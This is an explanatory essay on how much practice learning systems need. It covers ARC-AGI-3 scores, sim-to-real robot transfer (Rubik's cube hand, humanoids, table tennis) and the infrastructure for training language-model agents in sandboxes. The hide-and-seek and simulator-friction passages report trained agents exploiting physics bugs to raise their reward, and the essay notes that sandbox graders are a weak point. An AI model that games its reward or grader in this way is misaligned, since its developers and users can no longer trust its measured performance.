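*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 games that test how quickly people and machines learn something new. Its designers tried to make prior knowledge equal by relying only on what they regard as basic: objects, simple geometry, intuitive physics, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers, familiar pictures, or conventions such as green for "go". Each has several levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a pointer, and has to work out both the rules and the aim. Most of the games are secret.

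The score depends on the number of actions. If the median person who completed a level took h actions and the machine took a, then

level score = (h/a)²

up to a ceiling slightly above 1. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The test also stops a machine at five times the human number of actions, so it can't make up for slow learning with thousands of attempts, as OpenAI Five did. Thinking between actions costs nothing.

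ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one on their first try. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. Everyone who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 people finished another. A typical attempt lasted seven or eight minutes. The median also leaves out people who never completed the level, so a machine that scores 100% has done better than a typical member of the public.

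When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by two models from that spring, whose scores were 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model correctly noticed what an action did but then drew a wrong conclusion about the game as a whole.

By September, machines had caught up with people. These scores are from one of the secret sets, under two arrangements. In the standard arrangement, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, the model also keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses that reasoning when it gets too long.

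| Model | Released | Standard | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other standard scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and the other high scores come from ARC Prize's results page. That page doesn't state which arrangement was used for Claude Fable 5.2, but its figures for the other models match their adapter scores.

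GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a machine understood a game, it usually played with about as few actions as a person, although ARC Prize had expected machines to need more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games. Astra kept compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and which actions to take in what order. When it could also run code, it wrote simulators and planners for individual games. This looks a lot like how psychologists had explained human efficiency, which was that people build and use models.

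OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how, in July, keeping the reasoning and condensing old text tripled GPT-5.6's score with no further training. Without a memory of why it tried something, a model has to try it again, which uses up actions.

An agent built on an open model did nearly as well without internet access. Frieder (2026) reports in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* that it scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard. The agent tests guesses about the rules with short runs of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. It does not train any weights on the test games. By contrast, the winner of a preview contest in August 2025 trained a small network by reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58%. The preview used only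 three hidden games, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

These models start with a great deal of knowledge from text and earlier training, and the score doesn't include that practice. Their results show that a machine can learn an unfamiliar game from very little experience after extensive preparation, as people do, but not that the preparation was efficient. Some of the preparation may have closely resembled the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that training on similar puzzles inflated results on its two earlier benchmarks, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could generate similar games in the same way. Keeping the test games secret makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

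The models also use far more computation than a person. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $340 a game, while people earned around $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Like EfficientZero, Astra needs less experience because it does more computation on each piece of it.

### When speed makes up for inefficiency

A learner that needs a lot of practice does well when practice is easy to get and the simulator is accurate. Dota met both conditions because the simulator was the game itself. Failures there also did no harm. A policy that fails in 1% of a million attempts has failed 10,000 times, which hardly matters in a simulator but would be unacceptable with real cars or patients.

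Outside a simulator, a thousand machines working without a break would need 45 years to collect as much practice as OpenAI Five. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that needing this much practice can be impractical outside a game or simulation, and named reducing the amount as a next challenge. Some trials are also slow, such as a planting scheme that gives one result a season, and running more copies doesn't make each one faster. If a simulator is inaccurate, more practice in it makes the policy better at the wrong task.

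Between these extremes, a program can get more training from a small amount of real experience by replaying it or by practising in a world model learned from it. Two hours of play, as in Atari 100k, would be feasible on a physical machine. But the emulator stops while the sample-efficient Atari methods compute, an advantage they would not have on a physical machine. In real time, at 15 steps a second, BBF would have 67 milliseconds to choose an action and make eight updates. ARC-AGI-3 is also turn-based, so a model can spend minutes computing each action.

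### Learning from one stream in real time

An agent that learns in the physical world may have only one body, which it can't pause, copy or return to an earlier moment. It then has a single stream of experience, with k and N both fixed at 1. This makes training difficult because learning from one step at a time is unstable and the world changes while the agent computes.

*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood, 2024) describes programs that update the network after every step and then discard the step, with no replay buffer or batch. Earlier attempts at this tended to fail because one unusual step could change the weights drastically, with no other data to average it out. The researchers limit the size of each update and rescale observations and rewards to a steady range. They also keep a fading record of recent gradients, so that a reward strengthens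 the actions that led up to it and not just the last one. On several standard sets of tasks, the programs learned about as much from each step as methods that use batches.

That removes the need for a large memory, but learning from a single stream is still slow. A million steps at 15 a second take 18.5 hours, and many tasks need several million.

The second difficulty gets worse with larger networks, which take longer to choose an action. Riemer and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024). If choosing an action takes half a second and the agent must act every tenth of a second, five copies of the network can start at staggered times so that one finishes whenever an action is due. Each action still responds to what the agent observed half a second earlier, so this works better for games like *Pokémon*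 than for catching a ball.

In 2025 John Carmack, a games programmer who now runs the AI company Keen Technologies, showed that methods that do well in Atari emulators can have trouble with the same games on a real console. In his demonstration, a camera watched the screen and motors moved the joystick. The trouble came from delays between seeing and acting, which an emulator doesn't have.

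## Moving skills from simulation to real robots

The sim-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a policy trained in simulation acts in the physical world. One cause is delays like those on John Carmack's real console. Another is that simulators get friction, weights and images slightly wrong. A high experience rate doesn't close the gap by itself, and can widen it.

### Errors that matter to a robot

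Friction is hard to get right in simulation because a robot may cross several surfaces in a day. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two walking policies for a four-legged robot in simulation, one with the floor's friction coefficient fixed at 1.0 and the other with values between 0.6 and 1.0. They then sent the robot across a wet vinyl sheet ten times with each policy. It fell three times with the fixed-friction policy and never with the other. On carpet, the two policies performed about the same. The three falls are weak evidence, because even if both policies were equally likely to fall, all three would happen with the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten.

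A robot's motors respond to commands after a short delay. In *Booster Gym*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sent commands to a joint of the Booster T1, a humanoid robot, and observed movement 9 to 12 milliseconds later. Their policy acts every 20 milliseconds, so the delay takes up around half a step. A policy trained in a simulation without this delay may push again to correct a tilt it has already begun to correct, and overshoot.

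Sensors and cameras also add errors. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to estimate a cube's orientation from camera images. When the simulated training images did not vary in lighting, colours or camera position, the network was off by 4° in simulation and by 129° on the real cube. Random guesses would be off by about 126°, so on the real cube the network did no better than guessing. With varied images, the errors were 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° in reality.

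### Why more practice can widen the gap

During training, a policy improves its score in the simulator, which differs from the score it would get in reality:

simulated score = real score + error

Early in training, most changes that raise the simulated score also raise the real one, because a robot that can't stand does badly in both. Once the ordinary improvements run out, the easiest gains may come from behaviour that the simulator models badly. Suppose a normal walk scores 80 in simulation and in reality, while a shuffle that depends on the simulator's faulty friction scores 90 in simulation and 20 in reality. A short run may end with the walk, but a longer one finds the shuffle, and the gap between simulated and real scores widens. *Biologically Inspired Event-Based Perception and Sample-Efficient Learning for High-Speed Table Tennis Robots* (2026) describes this widening gap as a known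 effect of long simulation in fast-moving tasks. Parallel copies make the discovery more likely, since only one of them has to find the shuffle for the shared policy to begin learning it.

Such a trick can appear very late in training. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used self-play to train simulated players at hide-and-seek. Two teams of one to three players shared an area with walls, as well as boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place. At each step, the hiders got +1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. Neither team got a reward specifically for using the boxes or ramps.

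| Episodes so far | New behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away from the shelter |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelter |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage, but a seeker could bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, grab it and "surf" across the floor. This worked because the simulator applied the force that moves a player even when the player wasn't touching the ground. A real person standing on a crate can't drag it along by its handle, because their feet push back on the crate just as hard. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before building.

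In this case, the flaw was in how the researchers had defined the action of moving. Baker and colleagues also mention players that exploited inaccuracies in the physics calculation itself, and hiders that left the play area behind a shield of boxes. One of their runs took 132 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the stage with locked ramps. At that pace, surfing would take about four days to appear, and anyone who stopped training after two days would have had no reason to suspect the flaw.

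A robot engineer can check whether a policy exploits a simulator's mistakes by testing it in a second simulator before trying it on the robot. Wang and colleagues train in Isaac Gym and test in two other simulators. A policy that relies on one simulator's mistakes will probably fail in another with different mistakes, though the test can't expose an error that all the simulators share.

### Domain randomization and the Rubik's cube hand

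The most common remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the policy copes with the real values. If friction differs between simulated worlds, a shuffling gait that works at only one value no longer gets a high reward. Engineers don't need to know the true friction as long as it lies in the range they chose.

Choosing the ranges is difficult. If they are too narrow they may miss the real robot, and if they are too wide the policy may never learn the task. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice for a robot hand with five fingers:

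1. Training starts in a single version of the simulator, with values measured on the real hand. Each quantity, such as friction or the size of the cube, has a lower and an upper limit, which at first are equal.
2. For most episodes, the program draws every quantity at random from between its limits.
3. For the others, it sets one quantity exactly to one of its limits, draws the rest as usual and records how well the policy does.
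4. When it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. If the policy did well, the limit moves outward. If the policy did badly, the limit moves back in.
5. The process repeats for as long as training lasts, so the worlds become more varied as the policy improves.

By the end, the simulated Rubik's cube ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across and from 36 to 158 grams in weight, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8). The program also varied motor delay and sensor noise, and used random networks to disturb the simulation in ways that might mimic effects nobody had modelled.

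No single way of moving the fingers is best in all these worlds, so Akkaya and colleagues gave the policy a memory. As it handles the cube, the policy can store information about the current world and adjust its movements, while its weights stay the same. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took around four seconds. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down again. They also trained a small network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start, but more than 80% were correct after a few seconds of handling.

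They measured the benefit on an easier task, turning a plain block to one requested position after another. The table gives the average number of successes in a row, up to a maximum of 50:

| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranges chosen by people, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 15 hours | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
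| Automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

After 14 days, the policies with manual and automatic ranges were almost equal in simulation, but one did five times as well as the other on the real hand, so a simulated score is a poor guide to real performance. Despite the warning about long training, more practice helped on the real hand here, presumably because the simulated worlds kept changing and no trick worked for long. The figures for the real hand come from only ten trials each, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

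A physical robot changes too. One of OpenAI's earlier policies averaged 18.8 successes on the block task. After Akkaya and colleagues modified the hand and its surroundings, the same policy averaged 4.0.

For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy only had to make the moves without dropping the cube. It trained for about 13,000 simulated years over several months, on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. The researchers then tested it ten times on a scramble that needs 26 quarter turns, the most that any position requires. With sensors inside the cube reporting the angles of its faces, the hand got at least halfway in 60% of trials and finished in 20%. When cameras replaced the sensors, it got halfway in 20% of trials and never finished. An otherwise similar system that used ranges chosen by people never got halfway, even with the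 sensors, though it had trained for only two weeks.

Randomization makes learning harder. When Akkaya and colleagues fixed the randomization ranges at their final width from the start, policies learned much more slowly, and the wider the ranges, the slower they learned. Randomization can also make a robot overcautious. Naik and colleagues tested three policies on the side of a slope in a hall that imitates the surface of the Moon. With a policy trained without randomization, the robot fell in nine of ten trials. With a policy trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees, it sometimes crossed and sometimes stopped halfway and stayed there, possibly because standing still had been a safe way to avoid the penalty for falling.

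### A walking humanoid in 15 minutes

Walking has been easier to transfer than handling a cube. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy trained on years' worth of simulated practice in a few hours, using thousands of simulated robots that each had different physical properties. The company then ran the same network, unchanged, on ten of its humanoids. Because no two robots are exactly alike, randomization has to cover the differences between them as well as the simulator's errors.

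Seo and colleagues, at Amazon, cut the training time to 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Their two methods, FastSAC and FastTD3, reuse stored steps, as Parallel Q-Learning does. They chose this kind of method because each step takes longer to simulate on rough ground, so it is wasteful to discard it after a few passes. They found that making more updates per simulated step usually sped up learning, and that batches of up to about 8,000 steps helped consistently.

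FastTD3 explores by adding random noise to the actions it picks, while FastSAC learns how random its actions should be, because its objective includes a bonus for unpredictability whose size adjusts during training. FastSAC did slightly better in several walking tests, and the researchers suspect that its exploration works better under strong randomization. An earlier version of FastSAC had been unstable, so they rescaled the signals inside the network, limited the initial randomness and averaged the predictions of two critics instead of using the lower one. For walking they set γ to 0.97, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 5% of its value, compared with 37% at the more usual 0.99.

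The simulated robots practised on flat and rough ground. Training varied the robots' mass, the friction, the delay before an action took effect and how strongly the motors corrected a joint's position. For one of the two robot models, it also varied the centre of mass. The simulator pushed each robot every five to ten seconds. In a harder version, with pushes every one to three seconds, PPO struggled but the two new methods did not.

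The reward has fewer than ten terms, where rewards for humanoids often have more than twenty. It consists of:

- a reward for moving and turning at the requested speed
- a reward for lifting the feet to a suitable height
- a small reward for every step without a fall
- penalties for leaning, for extreme joint positions, for crossed or badly angled feet, and for jerky changes of action.

The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up for longer, so it can flail early in training without losing much reward. The reward that Wang and colleagues use to teach the Booster T1 to walk has 22 terms, each with a weight chosen by hand. Seo and colleagues got the same robot to walk with their shorter list of terms, and used nearly the same list for the Unitree G1.

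Policies from these runs walked on both physical robots. Other policies, trained with FastSAC on four larger GPUs, made the G1 lift a box and dance for more than two minutes. The evidence is video without success rates, so it shows that the policies can work on a real robot but not how often they fail.

Four-legged robots, which balance more easily, can learn as quickly with PPO. Naik and colleagues ran 250 million steps in 8,192 simulated worlds on a cheaper gaming card in about 11 minutes, including three minutes preparing the code.

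Seo and colleagues argue that short training matters because nobody gets the simulator right the first time. Engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, see it fail in a way the simulation had not predicted, correct the simulator and train again from the start. If a project needs 20 rounds, 15-minute runs take five hours in total, while 12-hour runs take ten days. Training in OpenAI's work on the cube took so long that starting again would have lost weeks or months of progress, so the team mostly continued from old policies. When they wanted to change the network, they trained the new one to imitate the old one.

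Once training takes only 15 minutes, testing the robot and working out what went wrong probably take longer, and adding more simulated worlds can't speed up those steps.

### Table tennis against professionals

A table tennis ball can travel at more than 20 metres per second and reach the other player in under a quarter of a second. Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, which trains in simulation, is an arm with six joints on a base that slides in two directions. In *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) built its simulated version by measuring how each joint responds to commands, including the delay. They aimed to keep the racket within 0.4 centimetres of its intended position, a tenth of the ball's diameter, and within 0.003 radians (about a sixth of a degree) of its intended angle.

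In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had competed for more than ten years, and lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*. A year later it was beating professionals regularly. These totals come from the scores in Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), for matches between February and April 2026:

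| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hirano (women's) | 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Kihara (women's) | 13 | 3 of 3 |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 5 of 6 |
| Nagao (women's) | 195 | 3 of 3 |
| Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | 1 of 3 |
| Okano (men's) | 179 | 2 of 2 |
| Igarashi (men's) | 211 | 1 of 2 |
| Ono (men's) | 296 | 0 of 3 |

Ace won 17 of 24 matches and beat seven of the eight players at least once. Mukai and colleagues give eight out of nine, apparently because they count Shiomi, who came twice, as two players. Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women and four of ten against men. Miu Hirano, a double Olympic silver medallist, thought it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. She thought men might break through its defence with stronger serves or more power. Her estimate for men looks generous, because Ace lost three times to a man whose best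 ranking was 296. Ace hits the ball about as fast as the professionals but can't match their most extreme spin.

Ace won seven of the ten matches at which outside umpires were present. Some games ended 11–10, without the two-point lead that standard rules require. The players were also meeting Ace for the first time, and people who study a program can find weaknesses that a first opponent misses, as they did with KataGo. Only Shiomi returned. She won one of four matches in February and neither of two in March, but Sony AI was improving the robot throughout this period.

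Sony AI's account of the matches gives no training time, but it describes a slower version of the cycle that Seo and colleagues want to shorten. Since the 2025 matches, Ace had collected more data from highly competitive play, which the engineers used to correct their models of the ball's flight and of its contact with the table and the racket. These models combine physical formulas with networks that predict the formulas' errors. The engineers also added the recorded shots to the ones that Ace practises against, then retrained it. Ace still did most of its practice in simulation.

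Ace's engineers search for good serves in simulation and then test them on the robot. Originally, every simulated serve began with the same toss of the ball, and many of the serves failed in reality. Far fewer failed when the engineers added a form of randomization, making the search cover a range of tosses.

Other improvements were physical and could not have come from more simulated practice. Stronger motors and lighter parts let the arm accelerate faster. The time needed to detect the ball fell from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5, so a ball moving at 20 metres per second travelled 17 centimetres before it was detected, down from about 20.

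### Rebuilt scenes or real robots

A simulation of walking needs to model little more than a robot and some ground, and table tennis involves only one ball. A robot that packs boxes or folds shirts has to handle thousands of objects that nobody has modelled. In 2026 roboticists disagree about where robots should get the experience they need to learn such work.

One source of data is the robots themselves. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and joint movements, and a network then learns to imitate the recordings. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that the data fit the robot closely because they come from its own body, with its real friction and delays, so there is no gap between simulation and reality. But each recording needs a robot and a person to operate it. The operator often can't feel what the robot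 is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful. There is also no existing stock of robot data comparable to the text available for training language models, which one estimate puts at 300 trillion tokens.

Robots can also practise by trial and error without an operator, but a real robot runs in real time, so k is 1 and N is the number of robots available. Matching the experience rate of the ANYmal run, which used a single GPU, would take about 2,460 robots walking without a break. To match the practice OpenAI's hand had in simulation, 1,000 real hands would need 13 years, and they would not last that long. Akkaya and colleagues had to redesign parts of theirs because components kept breaking. A larger pulley made one wrist tendon last more than three times as long, and new tensioners made the finger tendons last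 five to ten times as long. Even so, they tested only seven policies on the block, with ten trials each, because time on the robot was expensive.

Real practice can be worth a lot more per hour, however, as the 20 minutes that Smith and colleagues' robot needed suggest.

The other source is simulations that copy particular real places. World Labs, a world-model company that acquired the simulation firm SceniX in July 2026, describes the method in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026). Engineers record a robot, its surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, and rebuild all of this as a simulation. They check the simulation by having the real and simulated robots make the same sequence of movements and comparing the results. They then create thousands of versions of the scene with different lighting, clutter, physics and camera positions. This is domain randomization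 with a more accurate base scene.

World Labs reports that policies trained in these scenes learned complex handling tasks with no real-world training data and then worked for hours on physical robots. It also reports that tests in simulation predict which policies will do better on the real robot. If that holds widely, it would remove much of the need for slow physical trials and be a clear advance on OpenAI's hand, whose simulated scores were so misleading. World Labs is reporting on its own product, however, and calls the results early. The phrase "no real-world training data" also leaves out the recordings and demonstrations used to build each scene.

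The roboticist Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, is confident that this approach will win, with conventional physics simulators rather than learned ones. He draws an analogy with language models, which first learned by imitating text and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning. He thinks robots are still at the imitation stage. They make too many mistakes, and people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task. He argues that robots will therefore need trial and error too, and that only a simulator can provide enough of it.

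The analogy with language models is weak in one respect, because a language model can practise mathematics without anyone having to simulate a physical object. World Labs acknowledges that an object's weight and friction may be uncertain, and that cables and packaging bend in ways that simple models don't capture. Naik and colleagues are optimistic about simulation but also make an exception for objects that aren't rigid. In *WEVO*, a robot improved after practice in a learned video model but got worse after practice in a hand-built simulator, which suggests a similar difficulty.

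## Language-model agents practising in simulated computers

A simulated computer runs the same programs as a real one, so language models that work as agents, issuing commands and editing files, can practise software tasks with almost no sim-to-real gap. Physical simulations are less exact; a simulated cable, for example, never bends quite like a real one. The agents practise in sandboxes, which are isolated simulated computers that a training system can create, copy and delete. The weak point is usually the grader, the program that checks whether the agent has done the task.

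### One attempt at a software task

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe a service that creates sandboxes for this kind of training at Amazon. In a typical task, the agent gets a fault report from a real software project and the project's code as it stood before anyone fixed the fault. One attempt goes like this:

1. The training system creates a sandbox containing the code and the software needed to run it.
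2. The model reads the report and writes a command, for example to search the files. The sandbox runs the command, and its output becomes part of the text that the model reads next. This is one step.
3. The model goes on reading, editing and running programs until it stops or uses up its allowance of text, usually about 16,000 tokens.
4. The system extracts the agent's changes to the code and applies them to a fresh copy in a second sandbox.
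5. The project's tests run there. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.
6. The system deletes both sandboxes and sends the rollout and the reward to the learner.

A reward of 1 means little until the learner knows how hard the task was. A critic could estimate that, but many systems simply let the model attempt each task several times and compare the results. The best-known version is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, then

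advantageᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The learner makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the group has no effect on the policy, as Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Li²SAO*.

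### Speed, copies and rest in a sandbox

A test suite that takes a minute on a programmer's computer takes about a minute in a sandbox, so the speed-up per world, k, is around 1. Faster sandboxes would not help much. In the attempts that Yan and colleagues sampled, the sandbox was idle for 74–91% of the time while the model wrote its next action. If every command finished instantly, an attempt would be at most about a quarter shorter. Extra machines can't do much to speed up a single attempt either, because the model writes one token at a time.

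That leaves parallelism. Over two weeks in October 2026, Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, most of which used 16 GPUs each. About 1.24 million of the sandboxes held an attempt, and the rest were for grading. Yan and colleagues estimate 3.3 to 3.75 hours of sandbox time for every hour of GPU time. With k at 1, that is also the experience rate per GPU. The ANYmal run's rate on a single GPU was about 2,460, roughly 700 times as high. The main reason for the difference is the size of the sandbox agents' policies, which were language models with 35 billion weights. If the ratio of sandbox time to GPU time held throughout, the 122 runs together collected eight or nine years of practice, in attempts of three to four minutes.

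Yan and colleagues put the cost of the sandboxes at 1.7–4% of that of the GPUs, and a sample of sandboxes used only about a tenth of the processor time reserved for them. In a separate test, Sandman kept 11,858 sandboxes running at once, though these were far smaller than the ones used for software tasks.

Creating many sandboxes at the same moment is harder. One group of runs needed an average of 1.8 new sandboxes a second, but 132 in its busiest second. Such bursts can overload the services that admit new programs to a cluster. In the largest group of runs, only 69.5% of requests for a sandbox succeeded, counting repeated requests. Twelve of the 39 runs in that group had trouble with admission, while the other 27 got a sandbox 99.7% of the time.

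The agents can practise around the clock, but the learner may still spend most of its time waiting for data. In three of the four groups of runs, it waited 65–78% of the time, leaving five to eight hours a day for updating the policy. To find the cause, Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 waits back to the attempt that ended each one. Getting a sandbox for the agent accounted for at most 0.9% of the learner's time. Running the tests accounted for 8–11% with one test suite and 38% with two.

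Adding sandboxes also doesn't add tasks, and each of the 122 runs used only 24 to 88 tasks. *ClawGym* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 13,500 office tasks, such as merging all the sales files in a folder into one table. It based each task on either an invented user with a job and habits or a list of things an agent can do. It also created the files the task needs and a checker for the result. Some checkers are ordinary code, while others use written criteria for qualities such as clarity.

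### Waiting for the longest attempts

Attempts at the same task can differ greatly in length. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DORA* that the longest 1% of answers are more than ten times as long as the median. They cite earlier reports that rollouts take up 50–80% of each training round. In synchronous training, most of the hardware sits idle while a few long attempts finish.

Cutting off long attempts would save time, but they often contain the most complicated reasoning, and the model would learn mainly from short attempts. Another option is to pause unfinished attempts at each update and continue them with the new weights. The model then has to process all the earlier text again, and different parts of the attempt come from different policies.

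DORA keeps several versions of the policy running at once. Each attempt finishes with the version that started it, while new attempts use the latest one. As attempts using the old versions finish, a scheduler reassigns machines to newer versions. It moves the remaining attempts to other machines, along with the model's stored calculations about the text so far. A limit on the number of versions keeps the policy lag small.

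On 128 GPUs, DORA processed 2.12 times as much text per second as synchronous training, but only 1.11 times as much as the method that pauses and resumes. Without the scheduler, rollouts took 2.3 times as long as in synchronous training, because machines stayed assigned to old versions of the model that had hardly any work left.

The Chinese company Meituan used DORA on 4,096 accelerators to train a model with 560 billion weights. Rollouts were 3.6 times faster for mathematics and up to 6.2 times faster for agent tasks, which vary more in length. Training as a whole speeds up less, by Amdahl's law. If rollouts originally took 50–80% of a round, making them 6.2 times faster would make the whole round 1.7 to 3 times faster.

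*MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's training system, which uses the pause-and-resume method and, like IMPALA, corrects for policy lag with recorded probabilities. In a test on 16 GPUs, asynchronous training finished 12,000 updates 2.4 times as fast as synchronous training (68.6 hours compared with 164.8). Halfway through, the two models were about equally accurate, at 48.8% and 48.9%. The test used a small model practising mathematics, so the gain may be different for software agents.

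*MOLT* also reports on much larger models. One with 753 billion weights used 256 GPUs for the learner alone, but it trained for only 28 updates and its reward stayed level. That run shows that the software works at this size, but it provides little evidence about learning. A 30-billion-weight agent that operates a desktop computer from screenshots improved from completing 51% of the tasks in a standard test to 56% after about 55,000 attempts.

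### Learning from one attempt per task

Group comparison causes a delay of its own, because the learner can't calculate any advantage until the slowest attempt in the group has finished. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, give each task a single attempt and compare it with the average of the whole batch:

advantageᵢ = Rᵢ − mean reward of the batch

A batch of 128 attempts can then cover 128 tasks instead of 32 with four attempts each. But success on an easy task now counts as much as success on a hard one.

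Two further changes keep training stable. The learner discards an attempt if its probabilities for the attempt's tokens have changed too much, on average, since the model wrote them. It also gives every attempt the same total weight, regardless of length. Failed attempts tend to be longer, so when every token had equal weight, failures dominated the updates, and answers grew until 45% of them hit the length limit.

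With these changes, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained stably for 6,000 updates at a policy lag of about four, and one with 30 billion trained stably for 1,450 updates at a lag of about eight. When Hu and colleagues changed only the comparison, their method's accuracy stayed within half a point of group comparison's. Long runs were needed to tell good settings from bad ones. For example, without the check for outdated attempts, accuracy kept rising for about 4,000 updates before it stopped.

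Neither formula distinguishes between the steps of an attempt. An agent that finds the faulty line and then spoils the repair gets the same negative advantage for both steps. A critic can separate the two, but only after it has learned how. Bai, Wang and colleagues trained one alongside a model that solves mathematics problems with a programming tool. At first, the critic's predictions were worse than always guessing the average. After 100 updates, the model was six percentage points behind one trained by group comparison, but after 500 it was 1.4 points ahead. On problems without the tool, group comparison stayed ahead on average.

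### Returning to a saved moment

In a sandbox, the training system can test directly how much one step matters by saving the sandbox's state partway through an attempt, returning to it later and letting the agent continue differently. The system can restore both the files and the text the model had read, so every continuation starts from the same point. People can replay some situations, such as a chess position, but they remember the first try and may be tired from it.

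He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, use this for training. The agent first makes one complete attempt. The program then finds the steps where the model was least sure what to do, which it measures by the entropy of the model's choice:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over the possible choices, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all choices are equally likely. At each of the chosen steps, the program restores the sandbox, lets the agent choose again and runs each new attempt to the end. It compares only attempts that share the same beginning:

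advantage = reward of this continuation − mean reward of the others from the same point

Comparing continuations from the same point removes the effect of luck in the early steps. Suppose half of all attempts open the right file early and 80% of those succeed, while 20% of the others do. Half of all attempts then succeed, and the variance of the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within each group, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The remaining 0.09 comes from whether an attempt opened the right file early, and it disappears when all the continuations start from the same point after that step.

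He and colleagues tested the method in a simulated online shop, on household tasks described in text, and on software faults. The first three rows give the percentage of tasks completed or, for the shop, the average score:

| | Online shop | Household tasks | Software faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group comparison | 62.1 | 60.5 | 24.0 |
| Best other method | 63.5 | 61.2 | 25.1 |
| Branching | 67.8 | 66.4 | 29.8 |
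| Hours for branching to match group comparison | 8.2 instead of 13.5 | 11.4 instead of 17.0 | 47.6 instead of 74.1 |

These results are for a model with seven billion weights. An eight-billion-weight model gained 4.8 points in the online shop.

The choice of where to branch made a large difference. In the online shop, branching at the steps where the model was least certain scored 67.8, branching at random steps scored 64.5, and branching where the model was most certain scored 60.8, which is worse than no branching. When the model is almost certain, the new attempts mostly repeat the old one.

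He and colleagues meant to give every method the same number of attempts per task, but their main setting used 13, while group comparison used eight. The extra attempts probably don't explain the gain, since 13 independent attempts scored only 62.4 in the shop.

Saving a software sandbox took 1.9 seconds, while an average attempt took about three minutes, and four branch points added about 4% to the time. The method works only if everything that matters is inside the sandbox, because restoring files does not undo an email the agent has sent or a change it has made to a live website.

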